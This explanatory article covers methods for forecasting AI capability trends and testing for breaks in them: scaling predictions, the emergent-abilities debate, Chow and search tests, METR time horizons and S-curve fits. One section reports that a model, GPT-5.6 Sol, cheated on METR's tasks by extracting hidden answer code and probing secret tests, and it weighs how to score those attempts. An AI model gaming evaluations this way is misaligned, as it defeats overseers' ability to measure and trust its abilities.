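The method was less accurate on transliterating phonetic symbols, where it missed the exact course of progress, and on school mathematics, where it was somewhat off when models answered without showing their working. On AgentBench, which tests whether models can carry out tasks over many steps, it accurately predicted GPT-4's score from weaker models in the main test, but its predictions were somewhat too low when the researchers held out a larger share of the models.

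The AgentBench formula gives programming much more weight than common sense. Ten more points on HumanEval, a programming test, add 0.26 to the log-odds, while ten more points on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, add only 0.03. A new model that is far better at programming should therefore be far better at AgentBench tasks too, a gain that its common-sense scores alone would not predict.

This is a weaker kind of prediction than OpenAI's, because someone has to train the new model and test it on the easy benchmarks before anyone can predict its score on the hard one. In July 2024 Ruan and colleagues clarified in the paper that their predictions start from benchmark scores, not compute. If a model suddenly improves at everything, its capability scores rise, which raises its predicted scores, and the method shows nothing unusual. It can detect only a model that does better on one task than its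 other scores imply.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some scores can't be predicted from smaller models. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As compute grows, the score stays near random guessing and then rises sharply.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of examples of abilities that appeared only above a certain amount of training compute. GPT-3 models scored close to zero at three-digit addition and subtraction until about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until 10²³. On MMLU, models trained with 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, and models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Some prompting methods show the same pattern. For example, asking a model to write out its steps before answering helped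 only above about 10²³ FLOP.

Their most instructive case is Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at it, even at full size. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design might be the cause and proposed training a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, essentially the same kind of model, with about eight times GPT-3's compute. PaLM did better than chance, so GPT-3's flat curve reflected too little scale rather than a limit of the method.

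Wei and colleagues noted that the threshold isn't a fixed property of a task, because better data can lower it. They also acknowledged that the scoring might be partly responsible for the apparent emergence. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring was the main cause.

Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with the same probability, and the answer counts only if all ten are right. The chance of a fully correct answer is the per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power.

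| Accuracy per step | Fully correct answers | −ln(accuracy per step) | −ln(share fully correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Per-step accuracy rises by 15 points, while the share of fully correct answers rises by 49. At 50% per-step accuracy, only 0.1% of answers would be fully correct, so weaker models would seem to have no ability even as they improved. The last two columns differ only by a factor of ten. If the per-step figure follows a power law in compute, the whole-task figure follows the same law with a larger constant, so the negative logarithm in OpenAI's HumanEval formula is a sensible choice.

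Schaeffer and colleagues rescored models' existing answers with measures that give partial credit, such as how many digits of a sum are right, and the sudden rises became gradual. "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric," Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

Part of the effect also comes from having too few models. The values below come from fitted curves that Ruan and colleagues published for four of the tasks on Wei's list. The curves express compute as the amount a Llama-2 model would need to do equally well.

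| Task | Compute for a 50% score (FLOP) | Increase in compute from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 4 × 10²² | 6 times |
| Two-digit multiplication | 1 × 10²³ | 95 times |
| Unscrambling words | 1 × 10²⁴ | 160 times |
| Questions in Persian | 4 × 10²⁴ | 80 times |

Nearly all of the rise in subtraction scores happens within a sixfold increase in compute. If a developer's successive models are ten times apart in compute, one could fail at subtraction and the next almost always succeed. The other rises take about a hundredfold increase, so they look sudden only on a chart with few models.

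The scoring argument doesn't fully explain the sharp rise. Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that it also appears on multiple-choice tasks, which have no chain of steps whose probabilities multiply. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models on MMLU and a similar set of Chinese exam questions. They replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability the model gave the correct choice, and with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. Performance still stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. They propose defining an emergent ability by the model's loss instead of its size.

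*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports another effect that persists when the scoring changes. The researchers trained models to add numbers and scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a smooth measure. The models still split into one group that had learned the skill and another that had not. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split this way, while the average over many runs rises gradually. A curve that fits the averages can therefore still fail to predict a frontier model's score, because a company usually trains its largest model only once.

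Smooth measures can also be poor predictors of accuracy. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examines token edit distance, one of the partial-credit measures that Schaeffer and colleagues used, on the word-unscrambling task. It reports that this measure barely separates easy questions from hard ones and is only weakly related to whether the answer is right. The paper also tests a different smooth measure and finds that even a precise forecast of it would give too noisy an estimate of accuracy.

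Schaeffer and colleagues have the stronger case that models' underlying skill doesn't jump, at least on tasks with many steps. Their explanation is less useful for predicting how much compute a model needs to start passing those tasks. Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists do not think the work fully dispels the idea of emergence. A good rule is to rescore older models with partial credit before calling a new ability a trend break. If their partial scores had been rising steadily, the sudden pass is part of an old trend.

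### Why training compute now predicts less

In 2023, pretraining compute almost fully described how much work had gone into a model. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after later training that used people's ratings to improve its answers. It is no longer safe to assume this, because developers now use large amounts of reinforcement learning (training by rewards for good answers) after pretraining, and reasoning models use more compute each time they answer. Scores therefore rose a great deal between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed.

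The Ruan data already showed the effect of answering methods. The fitted curves for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, give these scores for models equivalent to two sizes of Llama-2.

| How the model answers | Llama-2-7B equivalent | Llama-2-70B equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6% | 17% |
| Written working | 17% | 61% |
| Written working, most common of five answers | 18% | 66% |

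With the same training compute, the larger model scores 17%, 61% or 66%. On these curves, a model that gave only answers would need about 70 times more training compute to reach 61%. The benefit of written working also grows with scale, so an analyst can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points. These models also lacked the special skill at long reasoning that reinforcement learning adds.

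A formula for current models would need at least three inputs:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *α* + *β*₁ log *C*(pretraining) + *β*₂ log *C*(reinforcement learning) + *β*₃ log *C*(answering).

This is a natural extension of the earlier curve, but the GSM8K table suggests that the inputs also interact, which would require further terms. The last coefficient is the easiest to estimate because many companies let users choose how much effort a model puts into an answer, so testers can vary that input while the training stays fixed. The other two are hard to separate because companies usually raise both inputs in the same release.

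Outsiders also lack the data. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, citing competition and safety, so outsiders have had to work from estimates. Errors in those estimates matter more for some tasks than for others. If an analyst's estimate of compute is half the true figure, a model predicted to score 50% at unscrambling words will actually score about 65%, which looks like a modest gain over the trend. With the same error, a model predicted to score 50% on three-digit subtraction will score 84%, which looks like a large jump.

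Ruan's method needs no compute figures, so analysts can apply it even to models whose developers disclose nothing. Ruan and colleagues tested it with short prompts, written-out reasoning and simple agent software, but left heavier use of compute at answer time to future work. They also did not account for test questions leaking into training data, which would raise the easy scores that every prediction is based on. For a release in 2026, an analyst should at least run all the models at comparable effort and refit the weights on recent reasoning models, since the published weights come from models of 2024 and earlier.

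## Testing whether the rate of progress changed

Once several later models exist, analysts can test whether the pace of progress changed by comparing a trend that allows a change with one that assumes a constant pace, and checking whether the first fits better by more than chance would explain. Most of these tests come from economics, where researchers have far more data points than are available for AI.

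### One line against two at a known date

The simplest test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960, needs a suspected date. The analyst fits one straight line to all the scores, then separate lines to the scores before and after that date. For each fit, the residual sum of squares adds up the squared distances between the scores and their line. Two lines fit at least as well as one even when nothing has changed, so the test compares the improvement with the remaining scatter:

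*F* = ((*R*₁ − *R*₂) / *k*) / (*R*₂ / (*n* − 2*k*)).

*R*₁ is the residual sum for one line, *R*₂ is the residual sum for two lines, *n* is the number of scores, and *k* = 2 is the number of coefficients in each line (a starting level and a slope).

Suppose eight models, released at times 0 to 7, score 1, 2, 4, 5, 9, 12, 16 and 19. A single line leaves a residual sum of squares of 11.33. Two lines split after the fourth model, with slopes of 1.4 and 3.4, reduce it to 0.4. So *F* = ((11.33 − 0.4) / 2) / (0.4 / 4) = 54.7. If the pace had never changed, *F* would exceed 6.94, the critical value, only 5% of the time and would reach 54.7 about once in 800 times, so the analyst can be confident that the pace changed.

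If noisier scores had left a residual sum of 4 around the two lines, *F* would be 3.7 and the analyst would not detect the break. The split would still remove almost two-thirds of the residual sum, but chance alone would produce a reduction at least that large about 12% of the time. With eight scores, the test detects a break only if the residual sum around the two lines is less than about 2.5. Failing to find a break with so few models is therefore weak evidence that the pace was steady.

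Separate lines allow both a jump in level and a change in slope, so a high *F* doesn't show which one happened. A bent line, whose two parts have to meet, allows only the slope to change. On the original scores, a line with a bend at time 3 leaves a residual sum of squares of 0.47, hardly more than the 0.4 left by separate lines. Testing the jump alone gives an *F* of 0.7, well below the critical value of 7.71. These scores support a slope change but give no evidence of a jump.

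The test assumes that the analyst chose the date without looking at the scores. The release date of the first reasoning model would qualify if the analyst picked it because the training method was new, but not if they picked it because the chart bends there. The test also assumes that the trend is linear before and after the date, that the errors are independent and have equal variance, and, in small samples, that the errors are normally distributed.

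### Searching for the date

Analysts rarely know the date of a possible change beforehand, so they calculate *F* for every possible split and take the largest value, known as sup-*F*. The example has three possible splits if each side must have at least three models.

| Split after | Residual sum for two lines | *F* |
|---|---|---|
| Third model | 0.47 | 46.6 |
| Fourth model | 0.40 | 54.7 |
| Fifth model | 2.87 | 5.9 |

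The old critical value of 6.94 is now too low, because each extra date tested is another chance to get a large *F* by luck. Ten independent tests on data with no break would produce at least one result past the 5% threshold 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real increase in false positives is smaller, but still large. A safe correction for three dates is to test each one at the 1.67% level, which raises the critical value to 13.5. An *F* of 9 would then be significant only if the date was fixed in advance.

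Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, calculated critical values for large samples. When two coefficients can change, the 5% critical value is 5.97 for a single fixed date and 11.72 for a search over the middle 70% of the data. His statistic is about twice *F* in this case. The values assume that the explanatory variable behaves the same way throughout the sample, but a calendar date always increases, so they are a rough guide for trend lines.

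Even with suitable data, the tables can give p-values that are too small. In *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) searched for a break in an equation for US economic output, fitted to about 200 quarters of data. The largest statistic was 27, which has a p-value of 0.008 under Andrews's theory, so a result this large would be very rare without a break. Hansen then used a bootstrap: he simulated output data with no break, reran the whole search on each simulation and counted how often the largest statistic reached 27. This gave a p-value of 0.106, so the apparent break was no longer significant. He concluded that the search test finds far too many breaks in small samples. This matters for AI trend lines, which usually have only ten or twenty models.

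O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, show that the tabulated values also perform poorly when the errors vary in size, as they do on Epoch AI's index. They recommend a "wild" bootstrap, which builds each simulated score from the actual score's distance from the fitted line, for instance by flipping the sign of that distance at random, so that noisy scores stay noisy in the simulations.

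The search is weakest for recent breaks. Hansen recommends leaving out candidate dates in the first and last 15% of the data, because a line can fit almost any two or three points. With 20 models, that rules out a break among the newest three, usually the ones in dispute. He also describes a test for recent breaks, which compares how far the latest few observations fall from the old pattern with the same distance for every earlier run of equal length. With 12 old models and 3 new ones, there are only ten earlier runs, so the p-value can change only in steps of 10%.

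### Penalising extra parameters

Another way to compare curves is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges each curve for its complexity:

BIC = *n* ln(*R* / *n*) + *p* ln *n*.

Here *R* is the residual sum and *p* is the number of parameters, including the breakpoint if the analyst searched for it. Lower values are better. Because the formula depends only on *R* and *p*, it can also compare curves that aren't special cases of one another.

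| Curve | Parameters | Residual sum | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 11.33 | 6.9 |
| Smooth quadratic curve | 3 | 1.81 | −5.7 |
| Line with one bend | 4 | 0.47 | −14.3 |
| Two separate lines | 5 | 0.40 | −13.6 |

Analysts usually treat a BIC difference of less than 2 as negligible, so the bent line and the separate lines are nearly tied. Both score much better than the single line. The same rule gives a rough range for the date of the change. Splitting after the third model gives a BIC of −12.3, also within 2 of the separate lines' best score, so the scores can't determine whether the change came before or after the fourth model.

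The BIC is an approximation for large samples, and its penalty is too small when there are only a few models. If the two separate lines had left a residual sum of squares of 4, their BIC would be 4.9, still better than the single line's 6.9, even though the *F* test for a break was not significant in that case.

Any breakpoint fit also returns a date, whether or not there was a break. In *Change point detection in ERA5 ground temperature time series*, a 2025 study of temperature records, researchers generated 1,000 artificial 70-year series in which warming began in year 35. The best-fitting break often fell in other years because of random variation. They also note that their two-part fit always assumes the data contain a break, so its date means little until the analyst has compared the fit with a single line.

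Smooth acceleration can also look like a break. Suppose eight models score 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 and 49, the squares of their release times. These scores accelerate smoothly, yet testing for a break at the midpoint gives an *F* of 40. Vera-Valdés (2026) proves in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* that, with enough data, a break test will find a break in any smoothly accelerating trend. A significant *F* therefore shows that a constant pace fits badly, but the estimated break date need not correspond to any event.

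Climate researchers have had much the same argument as AI forecasters. One group, using data to 2023, could not detect a recent surge in warming. Another, with one more year of data, reported an acceleration with over 98% confidence. Vera-Valdés added a curved term to a straight trend and found significant acceleration from 1970 to 2025 in all five major temperature datasets. When he repeated the test as each month of data was added, correcting for the 432 tests, he detected acceleration at any point in only three of the five.

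People who rerun a test after every new model need a similar correction, because the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each release. A later test can also reverse an earlier result. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* reports that conclusions about a slowdown since 1990 varied considerably from year to year as statisticians revised the data and new observations arrived.

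### Comparing forecasts of later scores

A more demanding test is to fit each curve to early data and see which better predicts the scores that follow. In the first example, a single line fitted to the first six scores predicts 13.2 and 15.4 for the last two models. A line through only the fifth and sixth scores, which assumes a break after the fourth, predicts 15 and 18. The actual scores were 16 and 19, so the forecast with a break was much closer.

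This method needs no table of critical values, and it automatically penalises needless complexity, because a curve that bends to fit noise will usually predict badly. It assumes that the later scores are new information and that the analyst did not use them to choose the curves. Epoch AI used this method to compare eight curves in April 2026.

Modeling a real break can make forecasts worse if the break is small. Discarding the older models makes the estimated slope more relevant but much noisier. With eight evenly spaced scores, the slope of a line through the last four is about 2.9 times as uncertain as the slope of a line through all eight. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, designed a test for this trade-off and found that, across many economic series, breaks that mattered for forecasting were much less frequent than standard tests indicate.

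Curves that fit the same past data well can also give opposite forecasts. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models METR's time horizons as two S-shaped curves, one for base models and one for reasoning, and predicts a plateau in the near future, while METR's exponential curve predicts ever faster growth. Because there were so few AI models, the paper compares the curves by their errors on the data used to fit them. Only results from later models, not these errors, can show which forecast will hold. In November 2026, METR found that growth had not slowed on tasks a program can check, which counts against an early plateau.

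The starting date of a forecast also affects the result, so a fair comparison repeats the forecast from many starting dates. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to frontier capabilities up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. They chose that date as the worst case because every model that set a record after it was a reasoning model.

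### Why related models break the assumptions

All these tests treat each score as a separate piece of evidence. But models from one company often share training data and methods, and sometimes the same underlying model, so if one scores above the trend line, the others probably will too.

As an extreme case, suppose that in the noisy version of the first example, where the residual sums were 11.33 and 4, every company releases each model twice under different names. The eight extra scores add no information, but both residual sums double, and *F* becomes ((22.67 − 8) / 2) / (8 / 12) = 11. The critical value for sixteen scores is 3.89, so the break that the analyst could not detect before now looks highly significant.

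Scores from related models partly duplicate each other. If the errors of neighbouring releases have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* scores carry roughly as much information as *n*(1 − *ρ*) / (1 + *ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, twenty scores are equivalent to about seven independent ones.

The scores of models from different companies can also share errors. On an index built from many benchmarks, a wrong difficulty estimate for a new benchmark moves the scores of all the recent models tested on it in the same direction. This shifts the recent part of the trend, as a real break would.

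The simplest remedy is to keep one model from each family, though this makes the sample even smaller. Another is to preserve the dependence in the simulations. Vera-Valdés did this for temperatures by flipping the signs of residuals in blocks of ten consecutive months. When he allowed for dependence in the test on the full record, the 5% critical value rose from 1.96 to about 2.5. For language models, the natural blocks would be families, but four families allow only 16 ways to assign the signs, too few to establish a break convincingly.

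### Planting accelerations in artificial data

Ho and colleagues built artificial histories to test how quickly an index like the ECI would reveal an acceleration. Capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, the rate they had measured for real frontier models, until a chosen date, when the rate increased by a factor of two, four or eight. Benchmarks became harder at a steady rate throughout.

The researchers turned these histories into patchy data like the data analysts really have. A typical set-up had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and they discarded scores near the floor or ceiling. They then estimated capabilities from the remaining scores and fitted a line with one breakpoint to the frontier models, estimating the breakpoint's date as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slope after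 the breakpoint to the slope before it exceeded a set threshold.

With moderate noise and every model speeding up, the method reliably detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Larger accelerations were only slightly quicker to detect. Noise mattered most, since raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

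After three months at double the old pace, a model is only 0.14 units above the old trend. Scatter with a standard deviation of 0.05, the paper's example value, is small compared with that gap, but a standard deviation of 0.2 would hide it.

The method also reported an acceleration in artificial histories that had none, 38% of the time on average and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. If there is a 20% chance that an acceleration is under way, and the method catches 90% of real ones, then in 100 such situations it would raise 18 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so fewer than 40% of its alarms would be correct.

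This happens because the rule uses only the ratio of the two slopes and doesn't account for how uncertain each one is. The slope after a recent breakpoint is based on few models, so it can easily come out twice as steep by chance. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc, suggest better statistical tools for future work, and recommend using an alarm only as a reason to investigate further.

On real scores since 2023, the method put the breakpoint in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, or 1.95 times as steep, just under the researchers' threshold of two. When they added the sparser data from before 2023, the ratio fell to 1.7 and the breakpoint moved to mid-2024. They note that METR's time horizons showed a similar change in 2024, when the doubling time fell from seven months to four, making growth 1.75 times as fast. That agreement is more persuasive than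 the ratio, because artificial data with a steady trend often crossed the same kind of threshold. But the two measures aren't fully independent, since they track many of the same models.

### TasteVal's break in December 2025

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) used a proper search test. It measured how well models choose and interpret experiments in AI research. Each model proposed experiments on eight research tasks, and the same separate coding agent ran them for every model. The main result is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the best human expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. A model that needs half the expert's time has a multiplier of 2.

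They plotted the logarithm of the multiplier against release date. A single straight line fitted poorly, with an R² of 0.82, and ran below the scores at both ends and above them in the middle. They then calculated *F* at every release date with at least three models on each side. The largest value was 26.5, on 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Fitting separate lines before and after that date raised the R² to 0.96.

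To judge whether an *F* of 26.5 was unusual, Jaffe and Sherburn built 3,000 artificial series with no break by adding randomly drawn residuals back to the single line. They then searched each series for its best break date, and fewer than one in a thousand produced an *F* that large. Searching the artificial series the same way as the real one accounts for the freedom to choose the date.

Before the break, the multiplier doubled every 14 months, with a 95% interval from 6.6 to 54. Afterwards it doubled every 3 months, with an interval from 1.7 to 5. Jaffe and Sherburn also resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and chose the break date again each time. The break fell at GPT-5.2's release in 48% of samples and at GPT-5.4's in 20%, so the date is much less certain than the acceleration. The break was significant in at least 91% of samples under every variation they tried except dropping the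 two newest models, which lowered the share to 82%.

Drawing residuals at random treats the models as independent, but all the models in the fit come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and ten of them came out within about nine months after GPT-5.2, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests. The test also compares one line with two, so it can't rule out a smooth acceleration with no particular starting date, which would leave the same pattern of residuals.

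Whether a break appears also depends on the measure. From the same runs, Jaffe and Sherburn calculated a performance multiplier, which compares a model's final score with the expert's and ignores how long the model took. The largest *F* for this measure, also in December 2025, was 7.2, which would have been significant at the 1% level if the date had been fixed in advance. Compared with artificial series searched the same way, the p-value was 0.12, so they kept a single trend with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

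The way an expert's progress slows over time may explain part of the difference. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 hours for the rest. A model that reaches 90% of that score in 40 hours has a compute multiplier of 0.5, and one that matches the expert in 40 hours has a multiplier of 1. The second model's score is a ninth higher, but its multiplier is twice as large. As models approach the level where experts improve slowly, steady gains in the quality of their results can therefore appear as a sharp acceleration in computing time saved.

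## How analysts' choices shape the answer

Jaffe and Sherburn found a break in one of their two measures and published the results for both. If an analyst had glanced at the charts, judged the compute multiplier the more sensitive measure and tested only that one, they would have reported a very strong finding, even though their calculations were honest. Statisticians call this problem the garden of forking paths.

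### One test, chosen after seeing the data

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) compares several ways of running a test. Let *y* be the data and *φ* the analyst's choices, such as which cases to leave out. An analyst who fixes *φ* in advance calculates the test statistic *T*(*y*; *φ*). An analyst who is fishing runs many tests and reports the best one. Most researchers run a single test, *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)), but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently.

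A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. That probability depends on what the analyst would have done if the data had been different.

Two psychology papers from 2013 tested whether women's behaviour changes at the fertile stage of the menstrual cycle. One compared days 6 to 14 with all other days. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Both found a significant effect, and each team could defend its choice of days. Gelman and Loken conclude that the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest, but they don't accuse either team of cheating.

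Suppose an analyst believes that reasoning models sped up AI progress. A bend in the trend line at o1-preview, the full version of o1 or o3 would seem to confirm this. The analyst can also choose the index or the time horizon, a 50% or an 80% success rate, a long or a short baseline, and public models or all models. With three dates and two options for each of the other four choices, there are 48 possible analyses, and the analyst may run only one.

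Gelman and Loken add that forking paths do little harm when the real difference is large and the measurements are precise. AI's overall growth meets both conditions. In METR's figures, the 50% time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in under three years, and no reasonable change of method comes close to erasing a ninetyfold rise. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, so the fitting can't have produced the growth. Conclusions about whether the pace changed over a few months are much more sensitive to analysts' choices.

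### Where the line starts

When METR moved to its larger task suite in January 2026, it published doubling times for three periods on both suites.

| Models released since | Old suite, 170 tasks | New suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top right number in the table uses old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR didn't retest. A constant pace would give roughly the same doubling time in all three periods, so the table is some evidence of acceleration. But a trend line that starts where the chart begins to steepen will show the fastest pace, and METR gives no margin of error for the period since 2024.

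Forecasts depend heavily on the starting year. A year after Claude Opus 4.5, the best model would have a horizon of 19 hours at the new suite's slowest pace, 37 hours at its middle pace and 93 hours at its fastest.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR changed its task suite, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell by about a fifth, although the models themselves had not changed. The new suite lowered the scores of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

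The change then affected other people's forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group lists the switch to METR's new suite first among its reasons, which also include newly tested models.

Moving the start date has changed the estimated doubling time much more than adding models has. Poleg, who charts METR's results file, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023, with 26 models up to April 2026.

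### How far one model's score can move

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fit. The software had been penalising steep curves, which made each model's success rate fall too gently as tasks got longer (METR, 2026). For a strong model, a gentler curve reaches 50% at a longer task, so the mistake inflated the newest scores. The correction cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut equals about a month of progress.

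METR then tested how much other reasonable choices mattered, focusing on Claude Opus 4.6, which was closest to the limit of the suite.

| Choice | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | About 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

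The second row is odd because better results on short tasks lower the 50% horizon. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon to 9 hours and nearly doubles the 80% horizon.

The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from excluding a handful of public ones. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% to 50% of the time on four machine learning tasks, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects the result just shows how much a few tasks can matter.

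The adjustment for errors in the human times is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true time. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data usually are. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to zero noise. It warns against relying on the exact figures.

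METR also tried eleven alternatives to its standard curve. Across these curves, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. The 80% horizon depends less on the scarce long tasks but is more sensitive to the shape of the curve.

Together, these choices can reverse a finding. Opus 4.6 came out about 75 days after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. The table uses the years-of-progress formula to show how early Opus 4.6 arrived under each of METR's three paces.

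| Pace taken from models since | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 173 days early | 28 days early |
| 2023 | 90 days early | 7 days late |
| 2024 | 37 days early | 29 days late |

An analyst could defend any of these six results, since there are good reasons for both long and short baselines, and private tasks guard against leaked answers. Yet the results range from almost six months ahead of trend to a month behind. These figures are rough and don't account for Opus 4.6's interval of 5 to 66 hours. Shortly before Opus 4.6 came out, a main author on the time horizon paper warned in METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

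### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon under three rules.

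| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Extending METR's three paces from Opus 4.5 to late June gives about 11, 16 and 27 hours. Sol is on the slowest of these lines under the standard rule, but far above all three under the other two rules.

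METR set its standard rule before testing Sol, so it could not have chosen the rule to get a convenient score. The rule may still give a poor estimate. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure probably understates its ability. Discarding those attempts leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, and based this partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to judge a model's risk, but Sol's result then can't also be used to test the trend.

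### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

Analysts can also disagree about the shape of the curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dated 9 February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted METR's time horizons with an S-curve:

*h* = *γ* / (1 + e^(−(*δ*₁*d* + *δ*₂))).

Here *h* is the horizon, *d* is the release date and *γ* is the ceiling. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, estimated at 6 June 2025, and slows afterwards.

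Their second model has two parts:

*h* = *γ*₁ · *b*(*d*) · (1 + *γ*₂ · *r*(*d*)).

The base ability *b* and the reasoning ability *r* each follow an S-curve, and *r* counts only for reasoning models. Because the two are multiplied, rapid gains in reasoning can keep the total rising steeply after base ability levels off. The total flattens once reasoning also levels off, unless someone invents a third component. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

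Ge and colleagues compared the curves on the same 15 models they had used to fit them, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two parts, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two parts, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Two parts, both exponentials | 2,875 |

They acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair. The two-part curves have more parameters, and METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, while the table measures errors in the horizon itself. Measuring errors that way gives the few longest horizons most of the weight. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of about 170 minutes by 10% adds nearly 300 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting twice GPT-4's five minutes adds about 25.

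The last row shows that the ranking means little. If the reasoning term is close to zero, the two-exponential model reduces to METR's single exponential, so it should fit at least as well. Its fit was more than eight times worse, which must be due to how the researchers fitted it.

METR explains that it doesn't use an S-curve because early data can't determine the curve's ceiling. Well before its inflection point, an S-curve with ceiling *γ* is almost equal to the exponential *γ*e^(*δ*₂) · e^(*δ*₁*d*). Doubling *γ* and lowering *δ*₂ to compensate gives nearly the same curve, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. METR's own S-curve fit put the inflection point far in the future, while a fit by Ge and colleagues, with a few more models, put it in the past.

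Later models soon exceeded the ceiling of the single S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for this curve was June 2025. METR's horizons on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4, and the curve's typical error was about five minutes, so its ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes. METR had already published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, though with an interval that started at 110. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours. Even if the new task suite raised the ceiling by as much as it raised GPT-5's score, to about five hours, Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice that ceiling.

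In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander mocks the forecast because the next model landed far from its curve. He compares it with official forecasts that kept predicting solar power would level off while it kept growing. But the miss is weaker evidence against the two-part curve than he suggests, because the curve's projection and METR's long-run exponential are nearly the same until about 3 July 2026. A model far above one in the spring was also far above the other.

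Only results from after that date can distinguish between them. METR's November update is one such result, and it is evidence against the plateau, although METR had changed the tasks again.

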